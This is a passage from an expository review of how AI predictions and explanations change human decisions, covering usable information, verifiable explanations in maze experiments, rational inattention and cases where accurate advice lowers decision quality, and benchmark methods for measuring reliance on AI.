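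Now suppose a doctor can only multiply the odds of disease by one factor for a high left reading and by another for a high right reading. The risk is 30% among patients with a high left reading and 30% among the rest, and the same is true for the right reading. The rule with the lowest log loss therefore sets both factors to 1 and gives everyone a 30% risk. The record has no V-information for this doctor, who treats nobody and earns 0.

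An explanation that reports whether the arms differ lets the doctor use a single factor, multiplying the odds by nine if they do. V-information rises from 0 to 0.102 nats, which is all the information in the record, and the payoff rises to 1.25.

Payoff can still improve when log loss gets worse. The same doctor could triple the odds for a high left reading and divide them by three for a high right one. The probabilities would be worse, but the doctor would treat only patients with a high left and a normal right reading, for a payoff of 0.625. The explanation would then add 0.625 instead of 1.25.

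A calibrated score of 50% or 10% would help this doctor just as much as the explanation. Like an explanation, a prediction is a processed version of the record, and it is usually the easiest one to use. Usable information therefore explains why predictions help people, but an explanation has to offer something the prediction doesn't, such as a way to check it.

### Information that computation makes usable

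If t is the decryption algorithm and 𝒱 is a family of ordinary language-processing rules, then

I_𝒱(t(x) → s) > I_𝒱(x → s) ≈ 0.

Xu and colleagues say that this violates the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Data Checklist*, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. The dispute is about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and V-information has no equivalent rule.

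Lack of experience can limit a reader as much as lack of computing power. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a classifier whose accuracy approaches the ideal reader's as it sees more training cases. They prove that for any finite number of cases, some way of processing the input would make the classifier more accurate. The theorem doesn't imply that LIME or any other explanation method would improve accuracy.

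Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a later theory based on limited computing time. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(x)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(x) is the probability it gives to the data. The first term, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that a reader with that much time can learn. The second measures what still looks random.

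The researchers tested the theory on rows of 64 cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. The first row determines the row 48 steps later, so the later row is redundant for an ideal reader who has the first. The researchers trained language models to predict the later row from the first. The models learned quickly under one rule, slowly under another and not at all under a third, although all three rules are equally simple to state. So the later row would be worth very different amounts to these limited readers, depending on the rule. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure matters for a particular decision, so it can't replace a calculation of payoffs.

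### Three limited readers

An appendix by Guo and colleagues describes three readers who fall short of the ideal in different ways.

The misinformed reader sometimes misreads the record. If a needless treatment carries a penalty of 15, a doctor who confuses the blood-test and fever patients 20% of the time earns 0.45 instead of 0.75, the same loss as when the system swapped their explanations. An explanation that always names the right symptom is therefore worth 0.3, provided the doctor trusts it more than their own reading. It can't add information missing from the record, and printing the blood test in larger type might work just as well.

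The misoptimising reader knows the risks but sometimes chooses the wrong action. Guo and colleagues use a softmax rule, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If treatment is worth g on average, the doctor treats with probability

e^g / (1 + e^g).

In the original treatment example, this doctor makes the wrong choice for 1.8% of patients who score 60% and 2.9% of those who score 10%. The doctor therefore earns 1.51 instead of 1.6, so an explanation that adds no information about the patient can be worth at most 0.09 to this doctor.

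Guo and colleagues suggest that such a reader could use the explanation to estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and weight it accordingly. If the doctor follows the prediction with that probability and otherwise chooses as before, the payoff rises to 1.58. But a calibrated confidence score already gives the probability, so the doctor could do this without an explanation.

The uninformed reader doesn't know how the record or the predictions relate to the state, so feature weights are useless to them and only a direct statement of the prediction's reliability would help.

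Some readers also update their beliefs incorrectly, and more information can harm them. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a proof by Whitmeyer that, for a broad class of non-Bayesian updating rules, a more informative signal lowers the payoff in some decision. Suppose a doctor overreacts to evidence by squaring the factor by which it should change the odds. An explanation splits patients with a 30% risk into two equal groups, at 32% and 28%. Both are below the one-third threshold for treatment, so a doctor who updates correctly would treat neither. The overreacting doctor mistakes the 32% risk for 34%, treats that group, and loses 0.1 per patient on average. V-information can't capture this harm, because its definition lets the reader ignore the signal.

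### Explanations as certificates

Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Finding out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match can take exponentially many steps, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border once. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Following the line is much easier than finding a path. If the line never crosses a wall, the answer is right. If it does cross one, the person can still solve the maze alone. An ideal reader wouldn't need the line, because they could work out the answer from the maze itself.

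Checkable answers can make even a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI picks the right label for an image from 1,000 options only 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always recognise a right answer from the AI, the two together are right in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

of cases. This assumes that the AI is no less likely to be right on the images the person would get wrong.

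Many explanations that look like certificates prove less than they seem to. An illegal path doesn't show that a maze has no way out, and a path to one of three exits doesn't prove that it is the nearest exit. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise can't prove that a film review is positive, because the rest may be scathing.

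A certificate doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. If the path is legal, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it by searching or guessing.

### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

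| Comparison | Maze size | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or suggestion alone | 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Highlighted or written path | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower with the highlighted path |
| Written path or suggestion alone | All three | No clear difference |

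The results fit the idea of a certificate, except that the researchers had also expected highlighting to help in the medium mazes. A path saves little work in a maze that people can easily solve themselves. The written path contains the same information as the highlighted one but is harder to follow. An unplanned analysis found that highlighting also made people's final answers more accurate in the largest mazes. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people more than a prediction alone without giving them any new information, because people who saw only the suggestion could already see the whole maze.

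The simulated explanations were unusually helpful, though, because every error showed up as a crossed wall, whereas a real AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In one small study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system that can detect a crossed wall can also reject the path, so by the folding argument nobody needs to see it. Certificates are more useful when only a person can check them, such as when a doctor must examine the patient to confirm a symptom.

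### Does an explanation have to allow verification?

Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer. The explanations allowed this in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Among the other 24 tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so when people saw only predictions and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. In two of the five successful tasks, people could also interact with the AI, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

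People can't verify the AI's answer in many of the decisions for which they want its advice. For example, nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld also point out that an AI can be right for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even a careful person has to solve the problem from scratch.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability is the same as usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the state. Explanations, predictions and features are correlated, so an explanation can improve a decision without proving anything. For example, seeing a patient's ID number among the feature weights proves nothing about the patient's health but can still change the treatment. Guo and colleagues add that even a summary of the model's accuracy, which is the same for every case, can help by encouraging people to use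 their own knowledge.

They are right that an explanation can help without allowing verification. Fok and Weld partly agree, since they treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that explanations sometimes expose an obvious flaw. But a certificate doesn't have to reveal the state by itself. Without the maze, a path shows only which exit the AI chose, and it becomes proof only when someone compares it with the walls. Fok and Weld's more practical claim, that explanations rarely help people who can't use them to check the answer, fits the experiments they collected.

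### Testing the intended reader

The decision problem alone determines the limits for an ideal reader, but whether a redundant explanation helps depends on the particular reader. The highlighted and written paths were equally informative, so only an experiment could show that people used just one of them. A different group, or the same people after training, might respond differently.

V-information can't replace such an experiment because it describes the best rule in a family, not the rule a reader uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems whose signals have the same V-information, although one classifies every case correctly and the other gets half wrong.

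*RORA* (2024) points out that a bad explanation can also score very high on this measure just by restating the answer. *REV* (2022) deals with this by counting only the information an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. However, if the answer is the AI's own, a high score shows that the reasons fit the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

Machines and people can also differ greatly in what they get from the same text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) examined more than six million Etsy product listings and measured how well a language model could predict from a listing whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings' usable information for the model rose by over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a separate study, the information people could use from the listings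 changed little or not at all.

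## Attention costs and how advice changes what people look up

People choose how much to find out before they act, and advice can change that choice. A doctor who has an AI's advice, for example, can still reread the record or order a test. The readers in the previous section had fixed limits on what they could compute, and an earlier calculation treated the effort of reading as fixed, so neither accounted for this choice.

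### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention, notably in a 2003 article. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to choices among a list of actions. A person first decides what to learn about the state, then takes the best action given what they learned. They maximise

expected payoff − λ × [H(prior) − average H(posterior)],

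where H(p) = −Σ p(s) log p(s) is the entropy of a belief, a measure of its uncertainty. The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the state and whatever the person learns, and λ is the price of one nat of it. The theory lets the person choose any signal at that price.

Suppose attention costs the doctor in the treatment example 5 per nat. The 30% prior has an entropy of 0.61 nats, so finding out each patient's condition would cost 3.05 and yield an average payoff of only 3, which is worse than treating nobody and investigating nothing. The best plan is to investigate each patient until the risk is either 67% or 9%, and treat those at 67%. The doctor then treats 81% of sick patients and 17% of healthy ones, for an average payoff of 1.82. Subtracting the attention cost of 0.93 leaves 0.89, so the doctor does better with an imprecise signal that takes less attention than with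 a perfect one.

Matějka and McKay prove that an optimal plan never leads to two different posteriors with the same action, because telling those cases apart would cost attention without changing anything. They also show that a person facing actions with payoffs v₁, v₂ and so on takes action i with probability

e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ e^((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ),

where αᵢ reflects how good the action looked beforehand. This resembles the softmax rule for the misoptimising reader, but this person always chooses the best action given what they know, and makes mistakes only because finding out more isn't worth the cost.

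### Prediction sets

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers, built so that a chosen share of such lists, say 95%, contain the right one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) use rational inattention in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* to explain how these sets could help someone who has to label an image from about 1,000 options. Identifying the label with certainty may take more attention than it is worth, so the person might rationally check only a few options. The set narrows the options without using any of the person's attention, so they can focus on those that remain.

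Suppose all 1,000 labels are equally likely, choosing the right one pays 10, and attention costs 2 per nat. Certainty would cost 2 × log 1,000, or 13.8. (Hullman and colleagues describe the cost as on the order of the number of labels, but when attention is measured by entropy, the cost grows only with the logarithm of that number.) Without a prediction set, a person following the best plan finds the right label 13% of the time. With a set of ten labels that contains the right one 95% of the time, the person ignores everything outside the set and is right 90% of the time.

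The AI computes the set from its probabilities for all 1,000 labels, so the set is a garbling of those probabilities, and an ideal reader would never prefer it to the full list. A reader who needs effort to take in each number might prefer the set.

Gans (2026) finds a similar reversal in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which compares training a model to report plain probabilities with building the user's payoffs into its training. Under the paper's main assumptions, plain probabilities are at least as good for every decision if users can apply the right threshold without effort. If using a detailed probability takes effort, building in the payoffs can be better because it compresses the output and saves the user from working out the threshold, but the developer then has to know the user's payoffs.

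### Why advice can't hurt when there are two states

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) study a person who gets an AI's input, decides how much more to find out, and then judges which of two states is true. A correct judgment earns a payoff of 1, and attention has an entropy cost. They prove that the AI's input never reduces the person's accuracy or their expected payoff minus the cost of attention.

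AI advice can also increase effort. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, a correct diagnosis is worth 1, and attention costs 1 per nat of information. Investigating is worthwhile only if the risk is between 27% and 73%, so an unaided doctor calls everyone healthy and is right 80% of the time. If an AI rules out the disease in 60% of patients, the rest have a 50% risk. The doctor investigates those and diagnoses 73% of them correctly, which raises accuracy across all patients to 89%. Missed cases fall from 20% of patients to 5%, while false alarms rise from zero to 5%. Boyacı and colleagues find that effort rises when a person's attention cost is high enough.

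*Does AI Help or Harm?* extends the accuracy result to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs. Its model has the same timing: the advice arrives free, the person chooses a costly investigation, and then they act. The paper judges advice by decision quality, which is the average payoff of the final action before subtracting the cost of attention. Let G(p) be the decision quality of someone who starts with belief p and investigates optimally. Advice replaces the prior p with posteriors p_y, which occur with probabilities α_y, so it changes decision quality by

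Σ_y α_y G(p_y) − G(p).

If G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, this change is never negative. If G isn't convex, some two-valued signal makes decisions worse for at least one prior.

Without investigation, G is the graph of the best available payoff, which only bends upwards. With two states, investigation replaces part of that graph with a straight line. In the treatment example, the line runs from 0 at a risk of 9% to 4.98 at 67%. The slope is 0 before the line, 8.7 along it and 15 after it, so the graph still only bends upwards. The next table shows the results when the doctor receives only the 60% or 10% score before investigating, and when the doctor also receives the explanation that splits the 60% group into 75% and 45%.

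| What the doctor sees first | Decision quality | Cost of attention | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.817 | 0.930 | 0.887 |
| Score | 1.817 | 0.197 | 1.620 |
| Score and explanation | 1.925 | 0.226 | 1.699 |

The score saves attention but doesn't improve decisions, because without it the doctor would have investigated until the estimated risk reached one of the same two levels. The explanation does improve decisions by letting the doctor treat the 75% group immediately and investigate the 45% group more thoroughly, although it was worth nothing to a doctor who had to act at once.

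### How accurate advice can make decisions worse

The guarantee fails with three states. In the main example in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, a treatment is very good for severe patients, mildly good for low-risk patients and harmful for a third group, for whom it is contraindicated. Not treating has a payoff of 0, and the attention cost is 1 per nat of information.

| Type of patient | Share | Payoff of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
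|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Contraindicated | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the doctor investigates and achieves a decision quality of 0.364. Attention costs 0.244, which leaves a net payoff of 0.120.

The AI then tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, whether each patient is severe. The doctor treats the severe patients immediately. Of the others, one third are low-risk and two thirds are contraindicated. Telling these two groups apart perfectly would gain 0.33 per patient but has an attention cost of 0.64, and the paper shows that no investigation with a lower attention cost is worthwhile either. The doctor therefore treats neither group. Decision quality falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but the net payoff rises by 0.180 because the doctor no longer incurs any attention cost.

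With the advice, the doctor finds the severe patients they used to miss, which adds 0.043, and avoids harmful treatments, which adds another 0.026. But low-risk patients no longer get treated, which subtracts 0.133. The doctor used to find many of them while looking for severe cases, and has stopped that search. This can't happen with two states, because there is only one distinction to investigate.

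The problem is which patients the AI flags. If it flagged the contraindicated patients instead, the doctor could treat everyone else without investigating, and decision quality would be 0.6, the highest possible.

Advice can also redirect attention instead of ending it. In another of the paper's examples, someone sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A right answer is worth 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one, and the attention cost is high, at 100 per nat. Without advice, the person always chooses an urgent category, even though 62% of cases are routine. For most cases, the advice raises the probability of "routine" to 70%. The person then labels 85% of those cases routine and gives less attention to telling the urgent categories apart. Decision quality falls slightly, from 4.594 to 4.567. The paper proves that advice can't reduce decision quality in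 sorting tasks like this one, with an entropy cost, if there are only three categories or if all categories have equal stakes.

Whether the advice does harm in the treatment example depends on who bears the attention cost. If the doctor can use the time saved to help other patients, the net payoff is the right measure and the advice is good. But a patient who misses out on treatment has reason to care only about decision quality, as does a hospital that judges the AI by treatment outcomes. With other cost functions, even the net payoff can fall. In one of the paper's examples, which measures uncertainty by a quadratic formula instead of entropy, advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and the net payoff by 21.1%. With that formula, the same investigation can have a higher attention cost after the advice than before it.

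### More informative advice

By Blackwell's theorem, a more informative signal is never worse for an ideal reader who acts on it directly. This guarantee doesn't extend to the quality of decisions made after an investigation that takes attention. *Does AI Help or Harm?* proves that whenever some harmful signal exists, advice can become steadily more informative while decision quality first falls and then rises.

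In the treatment example, the AI could first say whether the condition is severe for a growing share of patients, and then give a growing share of them full diagnoses instead.

| Advice | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.364 |
| "Severe" or "not severe" for half of patients | 0.332 |
| "Severe" or "not severe" for all | 0.300 |
| Full diagnosis for half, "severe" or "not severe" for the rest | 0.450 |
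| Full diagnosis for all | 0.600 |

The AI would have to fully diagnose about 21% of patients before decisions were as good as they were without advice. Advice can be informative enough to stop people investigating even when it is far from good enough to replace what they would have found.

### Explanations that are easy to read

The same paper adds a stage in which the person interprets the advice, at a cost, before deciding whether to investigate. In a numerical example, the person chooses one of three actions, such as a low, medium or high dose. The payoff is 4 for the right action, 3 for an action one step off and 0 for an action two steps off. Investigating costs 1.5 per nat, and the cost of interpreting the advice varies.

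| Cost of interpretation, per nat | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.467 |
| 0.227 | 3.452 |
| 0.300 | 3.479 |
| 0.400 | 3.599 |
| 0.414 | 3.712 |

When interpreting the advice has a cost of 0.414, the person ignores it and investigates on their own. When interpretation is free, they absorb all of the advice and investigate less, and their decisions are 6.6% worse. They do worst at an intermediate cost, where they understand only part of the advice but it still discourages them from investigating.

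These results also apply to explanations, because the model's prior can be whatever the doctor believes after seeing the prediction. Suppose the prediction leaves the doctor with the 30%, 60% and 10% probabilities from the treatment example, and an explanation then makes it obvious whether the patient's condition is severe. Decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the explanation is accurate and easy to read and the doctor draws the right conclusion from it.

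An explanation can also make investigation easier, which never lowers decision quality in this model if the person's starting belief stays the same. A lower attention cost λ leads people to learn at least as much, and they gather the extra information only if it improves their decisions. Halving λ in the two-state treatment example raises decision quality from 1.82 to 2.67. The highlighted maze paths helped in a similar way, by making the AI's suggestion easier to check. A summary of a patient's case can do the same if it names the test most likely to prove the AI's conclusion wrong and links to the result, whereas a short summary of why the patient is probably healthy may only make the conclusion easier to absorb.

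### How far the model applies to real people

The model's doctor knows how the advice relates to each state, how much attention each investigation would take and what it would reveal, and chooses optimally. Decision quality can therefore fall without laziness, overconfidence or misplaced trust in the AI, and training the doctor to interpret the advice correctly wouldn't prevent it. But real doctors often don't know what a test will reveal until they have done it, and they can't get any information they like for a fixed amount of attention per nat. The result in the treatment example still holds when its numbers change slightly, but that doesn't show how often real decisions resemble the example.

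*Does AI Help or Harm?* includes no experiment with people. It cites work by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) as evidence that AI predictions can crowd out human effort. The theory's distinctive prediction is that accurate advice can stop people from finding information that would have improved their decisions. A drop in effort is not enough to confirm the theory, because the two-state model also predicts that people will investigate less after useful advice, without their decisions getting worse.

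Experiments that record only final answers can't test whether advice changes what people look up. People who accept a wrong suggestion may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have reasonably judged that checking wasn't worth the time. The paper recommends recording follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records along with final decisions. An experiment could randomly assign people to see a prediction with or without an explanation, and compare what they look up. It would have to let them choose what to look up, since showing everyone the same facts removes the choice that the advice is supposed to influence.

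## Benchmarks that separate missing information from poor use of it

An explanation can fail to improve people's decisions because it contains no useful information they lack, or because they don't use the information it contains. Comparing payoffs with and without the explanation doesn't show which happened. Researchers therefore calculate what an ideal reader would have earned in the same experiment from different sets of signals, and compare people's payoffs with those benchmarks.

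### A benchmark for charts

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) developed this method to evaluate charts. In one of its examples, people see a forecast of the overnight low and decide whether to salt a parking lot. The penalty is 100 for leaving it unsalted if it freezes, and 10 for salting it if it doesn't. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

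An ideal reader with no forecast would never salt and would get an average payoff of −7.96, the rational baseline. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, the same reader would salt on the two riskier kinds of night and get −5.69, the rational benchmark. The chart therefore raises the average payoff by 2.27. A chart that shows only the expected temperature would not raise it, because that temperature is the same every night.

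Researchers can do this calculation before recruiting anyone. If they pay participants $1 per decision plus one cent per point, perfect use of the chart would raise average pay from 92 cents to 94 cents, so participants would have little reason to look at it.

### The scale for an explanation

Guo and colleagues apply the method to explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The following records for 1,000 hypothetical patients, with the original treatment payoffs, show how it works.

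| Record | Patients | Sick | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and high blood test | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Fever only | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| High blood test only | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Neither | 500 | 30 | 6% |

Suppose doctors see the record and the AI's predicted label, but in practice use only whether the patient has a fever. They also underestimate the risk for some patients. Of the 300 patients with a fever, they report a 50% risk for 200 and a 30% risk for the other 100, chosen more or less at random. They report a 10% risk for everyone else, and treat only the patients they put at 50%.

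Whatever the doctors reported, 60% of the patients with a fever are sick. An ideal reader who saw only the doctors' reports, and knew how often patients with each report were sick, would treat all 300 of them. Recalibrating people's decisions means treating each answer as a signal that the ideal reader uses as well as possible.

| Who decides, and from what | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ideal reader with nothing, R(∅) | 0 |
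| Ideal reader with an explanation that reports only the fever | 1.2 |
| Ideal reader with an explanation that reports only the blood test | 1.2 |
| Ideal reader with the doctors' reports, R(D) | 1.2 |
| Ideal reader with the full record, R(x) | 1.55 |
| The doctors themselves, B | 0.8 |

The three values of an explanation are differences on this scale. Its theoretical value is R(x) − R(∅), which is 1.55 here. Its potential complementary value is R(x) − R(D), or 0.35, which is the most that anything in the record could add to what the doctors' reports already reflect. Its behavioural value is the change in the doctors' actual payoff when they see the explanation.

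The doctors fall 0.75 short of the full-record benchmark. Missing information accounts for 0.35 of this gap, because their reports don't reflect the blood test. Poor use of information accounts for the other 0.4, because the doctors don't treat patients who can be identified as worth treating from the doctors' own reports. Telling them that a reported 30% corresponds to an actual probability of 60% would fix the second problem without any explanation.

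Suppose the doctors' payoff rises to 1.1 when they see the blood-test explanation, a behavioural value of 0.3. The gain could still have either cause, so the researchers should recalibrate the new reports too. If an ideal reader could still earn only 1.2 from them, the doctors just became more willing to treat fevers. If that reader could now earn 1.4, the doctors' reports now contain information about the blood test.

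This only works if people give detailed answers. If the researchers had recorded only whether the doctors treated each patient, the 100 undertreated patients with a fever would be grouped with the 700 who had no fever. The risk in that group is 22.5%, so an ideal reader would treat none of them and earn 0.8, the same as the doctors. The whole shortfall would then look like missing information. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for probabilities.

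### Information that people's decisions don't reflect

The complementary value covers the whole record. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, by Guo and colleagues, measures how much of it a particular signal V supplies. They call this the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D).

In the example, the fever explanation and the blood-test explanation are each worth 1.2 by themselves. The fever explanation has an ACIV of 0 because the doctors' reports already show who has a fever, while the blood-test explanation has an ACIV of 0.35.

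Analysts estimate ACIV with the two-model method described earlier, comparing predictions from people's decisions alone with predictions that also use V. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration in the model that uses V can make the estimate too low by at most twice that model's expected calibration error times the range of the payoffs. This error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the observed rates. With payoffs from −5 to 10, an error of one percentage point could make the estimate 0.3 too low, almost as large as the 0.35 in the example. By a similar argument, poor calibration in the other model can make the estimate too high. These are worst cases, but a small ACIV still needs careful checking.

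The instance-level version, ILIV, gives the value of one particular result. For the 300 patients with a high blood test, knowing the result is worth 1.17 each, because the ideal reader now treats the 200 who have no fever. For the other 700 it is worth 0, because it doesn't change who gets treated. The average over all patients is 0.35 again. The formula also covers false information. If the reader were told that those 700 patients have a high blood test, the reader would treat them all and lose 2.93 for each. Guo and colleagues use ILIV to build explanations that highlight the features behind the information people lack.

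Some data suggest that ACIV predicts how much people gain from an AI's predictions. Guo and colleagues compared ACIV with this gain in existing experiments on paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes, measuring payoff by squared error.

| Task | ACIV of the AI's confidence | Actual reduction in people's error |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Incomes | 0.115 | 0.014 |
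| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The two tasks with the highest ACIV also had the largest gains, but of the other two, the task with the lower ACIV had the larger gain. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. People's gains were only 12% to 37% of the ACIV, so a high ACIV shows room for improvement but doesn't mean that people will achieve it.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall differently. It considers cases where a person has already formed a judgment, the AI disagrees, and the person must choose between the two answers. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

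Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. In 50 of them, which the person could in principle recognise, the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 50 it is right 30% of the time. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers and always ignoring it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal reader would follow the AI only on the first 50 and get 80 right.

Now suppose the person follows the AI on 40 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, and gets 64 right. Their reliance level is 60%, while the best level is 50%. If they had followed the AI on the best 60 questions instead, they would have got 76 right. The drop from 80 to 76 is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often. The drop from 76 to 64 is the discrimination loss, caused by following it on the wrong questions. The baseline and the benchmark are 20 right answers apart, so the reliance loss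 is 20% of that gap and the discrimination loss is 60%.

Researchers more often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that standard, even the ideal reader is at fault for accepting five wrong answers and rejecting 15 right ones, though nobody could have avoided those mistakes with the information available.

The distinction changes how we should read the results on law-school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They found that explaining the AI's top answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and thought that explanations made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was best, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.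 A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, because people needed help recognising which answers were doubtful.

The reanalysis also covers an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's advice immediately and people who first made their own prediction. The reanalysis found that predicting first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. People who predicted first seem to have followed the AI at a more appropriate rate, without getting better at judging when to follow it.

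### Grouping texts and images

Analysts group similar texts or images so that unique inputs don't produce falsely perfect benchmarks, but small groups still make them too high. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss that nothing can predict. If the analyst picks the more common outcome in each group, the apparent accuracy averages 100% with one case per group, 75% with two, 62% with ten and 54% with 100. On new cases, accuracy averages 50% whatever the group size.

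Guo and colleagues choose the groups by a search, which they call coarsening. They split the data in half, group similar explanations, and then group similar inputs within each combination of prediction and explanation group, so that an input's group also determines its prediction and explanation group. They estimate the outcome rates on one half of the data and calculate the payoff on both halves. They try different numbers of groups and keep the number with the highest payoff, provided that the payoffs on the two halves differ by less than 0.01.

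Coarsening discards information. Two reviews in the same group may differ in a way that matters, and a person who reads them in full could beat the "upper bound". The model's prediction and the explanation might also reveal differences that the groups hide, so the proof that they add nothing to the input no longer applies. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants should see the coarsened inputs instead of the originals. This is awkward in practice, since doctors don't diagnose patients from a blend of several X-rays. It also can't be done for experiments that have already shown people the originals, including the two that Guo and colleagues reanalyse.

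The 2024 reliance paper handles this by calculating two benchmarks, one that is too high because it treats every input as unique and one that is too low because it groups inputs. Guo and colleagues use the high one for their main results. This exaggerates the discrimination loss, because it includes unpredictable outcomes among those people should have predicted. They report that their conclusions also held with grouped inputs.

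### Deceptive reviews and sentiment

The two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had opposite results. The first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half the reviews came from a travel website and half from people paid to invent them. People working alone did about as well as chance, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. The kind of help people received varied by condition, and about 80 people in each condition judged 20 reviews apiece.

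The second was Bansal and colleagues' experiment on whether reviews of beers and books were positive. People could already do this well without help.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heat map of important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Heat map of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
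| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 |
| Sentiment, beers | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |

Guo and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the available information people's decisions already reflected. In the deception task, decisions made without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value. The heat map and the similar reviews each supplied between 26% and 39% of what was missing. In the sentiment task, explanations alone sometimes contained up to half the theoretical value, but people's decisions already reflected almost all of that information. Guo and colleagues say a calculation beforehand would have predicted the failure.

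That is a convincing account of the sentiment task. The gains in the deception task probably had a different cause, because highlighting random words worked nearly as well as highlighting important ones, even though random highlights add nothing to the full review. The explanations may have made people more willing to follow a model that was usually right. Lai and Tan's results support this, since telling people that the model was 87% accurate improved their decisions about as much as explanations did.

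The comparison also favored explanations, because people without them saw only a label, with no confidence score or accuracy figure. In Bansal and colleagues' study, everyone who had AI help saw a calibrated confidence score. With that score but no explanation, participants judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without AI help.

The reliance paper adds that always following the model would have beaten people's performance in every condition of the deception experiment. Even an ideal reader could have gained very little by combining the model's answers with people's own, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations help people improve on an AI. The paper also found similar reliance losses with the heat map and the accuracy statement, but a smaller discrimination loss with the accuracy statement. This is surprising, since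 the statement was the same for every review and couldn't show which labels were wrong. Perhaps people who knew the model's accuracy overruled it only when they had a good reason.

The theoretical value in the deception task is also uncertain. If people's decisions were worth 10 points of accuracy and this was a fifth of the total, the benchmark must be close to 100%. That is well above the model's 87%, so the benchmark may be too high even after grouping.

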